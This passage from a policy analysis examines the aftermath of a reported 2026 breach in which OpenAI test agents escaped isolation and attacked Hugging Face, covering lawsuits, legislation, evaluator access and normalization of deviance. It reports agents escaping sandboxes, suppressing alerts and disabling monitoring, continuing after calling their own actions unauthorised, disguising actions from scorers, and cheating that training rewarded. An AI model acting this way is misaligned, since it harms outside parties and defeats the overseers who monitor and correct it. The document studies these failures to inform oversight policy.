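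OpenAI's version is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which study how AI models behave and how they work internally. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will look for misconduct in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

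Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to the evaluators it has since invited in.

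OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they may see or whom they report to. A company can therefore meet its terms with a much narrower arrangement than Amodei and Altman promised 17 days earlier.

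OpenAI has also called for a safety case before each large training run, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead. Most monitoring, by contrast, only reveals problems once a run is under way. But a company that judges its own safety case may approve a weak one.

### Whether the incidents led to mandates

Every frontier AI law in force or awaiting its start date in December predates OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July. Illinois, the last of the three states to act, enacted its law on 6 July. The breach gave the sponsors of the two main federal bills a vivid example when they introduced the bills on 23 July, but they had begun drafting both before the disclosure.

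Congress had passed neither bill by early December. It had acted within weeks of the Chatsworth train crash, but that crash killed 25 people. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and few people outside the industry noticed any disruption. The breach seems to have increased pressure for laws without being frightening enough to get one through Congress.

California responded more strongly. Newsom set up his expert panel after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and the panel's recommendations included the shutdown capability from the bill he vetoed in 2024. This is the clearest sign that the incidents changed a politician's position. But he had other reasons to act, since many people expect him to run for president and he has attacked Trump for leaving AI regulation to the companies.

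The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach. As introduced, it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The research model behind most of the attack was never on sale, and the attack began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was a commercial product. A court might accept that argument, but a bill intended for such cases shouldn't depend on the court doing so.

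A shutdown duty would also have addressed the wrong failure. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert, so it could evidently switch its agents off once it knew of the problem. A duty to monitor internal tests would have been more useful, because OpenAI needed to find out sooner, but none of the three state laws includes one.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. He called it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The suit would force the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If Bonta wins, a judge could impose a duty on OpenAI that legislators have not imposed on any developer.

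The suit is based on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than frontier AI. California's own AI law would probably have been harder to use, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, and the breach fell far short of both thresholds. General laws can cover harms that legislators didn't foresee, but they make it much less clear what a developer has to do.

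The financial penalty may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, which could cost far more.

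OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself, including the 80 incidents it reported and its admission that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had searched its records less carefully would have given him less to use, so the suit may make other developers reluctant to search theirs. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem, and if he proves this, the penalty for concealment might outweigh that effect.

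Bonta was already preparing to enforce AI laws before the breach. By November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). But the state had a strong financial reason to avoid acting against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

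### Necessary tools or unfit ones

Supporters and opponents of mandates can both cite the breach, and which side is right depends on the safety tool. Supporters can say it proves that developers won't protect outsiders properly unless the law makes them. Opponents can answer that OpenAI had tested its isolation and still couldn't make it work, despite having more money and expertise than almost anyone, so no government should require isolation.

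Opponents have a good case against a law requiring perfect isolation, because no developer can guarantee it. The agents got out partly through software flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI's later tests found more. But a legislature could require developers to test their isolation regularly and not to rely on it alone. OpenAI relied on isolation alone in July, when it switched off the classifiers and ran no reasoning monitors.

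That decision left OpenAI dependent on a single safeguard, as the trucks of 1975 were. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off the classifiers, because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to. A law requiring misuse classifiers to run at all times would have made that measurement impossible. Monitors don't cause this problem because they can run during a test without interfering until something goes wrong.

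The breach is stronger evidence for requiring monitoring than for requiring any other safety tool. The agents openly discussed what they were doing in their reasoning, and some described it as unauthorised before continuing. OpenAI also used records of the attack to test the system that reviews its customers' agents, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Such openness may not last. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These disguises were minor and aimed at the scoring system, not people. The agents did not disguise their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it could still have caught them. But Astra, released two months later, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A law could reasonably require developers to run monitors on all powerful agents,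 including those in internal tests, because an inspector can check whether the monitors were on. Requiring monitors to catch a fixed share of misconduct would be premature, since each new model may be harder to monitor than the last.

### How tolerated failures become routine

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why warnings like those in May go unheeded. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew members. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because each shuttle returned safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. This did not require anyone to be reckless, and the people who approved the launch believed it was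 safe.

Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of such drift. Pressure to deliver makes people who urge caution prove that something is dangerous, when others should have to prove it safe. People mistake past success for evidence of safety. Information gets stuck in one part of an organisation, and outside overseers grow too close to the companies. Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI development and conclude that a developer could complete every safety procedure and still be heading for disaster.

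The breach fits parts of this account well. One OpenAI team saw the warning signs in May, but the people handling the July outage didn't understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. But this was a failure to pass on information. A deviation becomes normal only if the people in charge know about it and accept it, and OpenAI's account of the breach doesn't show that they did. Barkett and colleagues cite the breach when discussing false confidence from past success, but the agents' escape doesn't by itself show that anyone had such confidence.

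Cheating by models is a better example. Researchers have known for years that models find unintended ways to score well, and developers generally fix individual cases and carry on. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had rewarded it. OpenAI had invested heavily in catching cheating, so it hadn't simply accepted the problem. Still, the industry was used to treating cheating as an engineering nuisance, and in July cheating led to an attack on another company.

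Barkett and colleagues admit that when a company revises its safety rules, their evidence fits either normalization, in which the company is drifting, or learning. They suggest that learning should follow new information about safety, whereas normalization should follow competitive events. By that test, OpenAI's wider monitoring looks like learning, while Anthropic's February revision looks like normalization because its new condition for pausing concerned the company's lead over rivals.

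However, the test can't easily show whether a developer changed its safeguards because it had learned something or because it was embarrassed. OpenAI had new safety information in late May, but it tightened its rules only after its agents had attacked another company and the public had found out. Its conduct in September is better evidence of learning. An agent reached the internet from a restricted environment, as agents had in May, but this time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had made repairs. State officials were watching by then. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states demanding answers about the breach. So it isn't clear that OpenAI would have stopped training without that scrutiny.

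Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that commercial managers can't overrule, and outside evaluators who don't depend on developers for money or access. They also want developers to show that a model is safe before each stage of its release. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same principle to serious alerts by stopping work unless somebody shows that the alert is false. The embedded evaluators only partly meet the recommendation for independent evaluation, because the companies chose them and still control their access.

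A few months of greater caution after an accident is also weak evidence that the caution will last. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster seals and reorganised its safety programme, but it then grew used to foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, until one piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.
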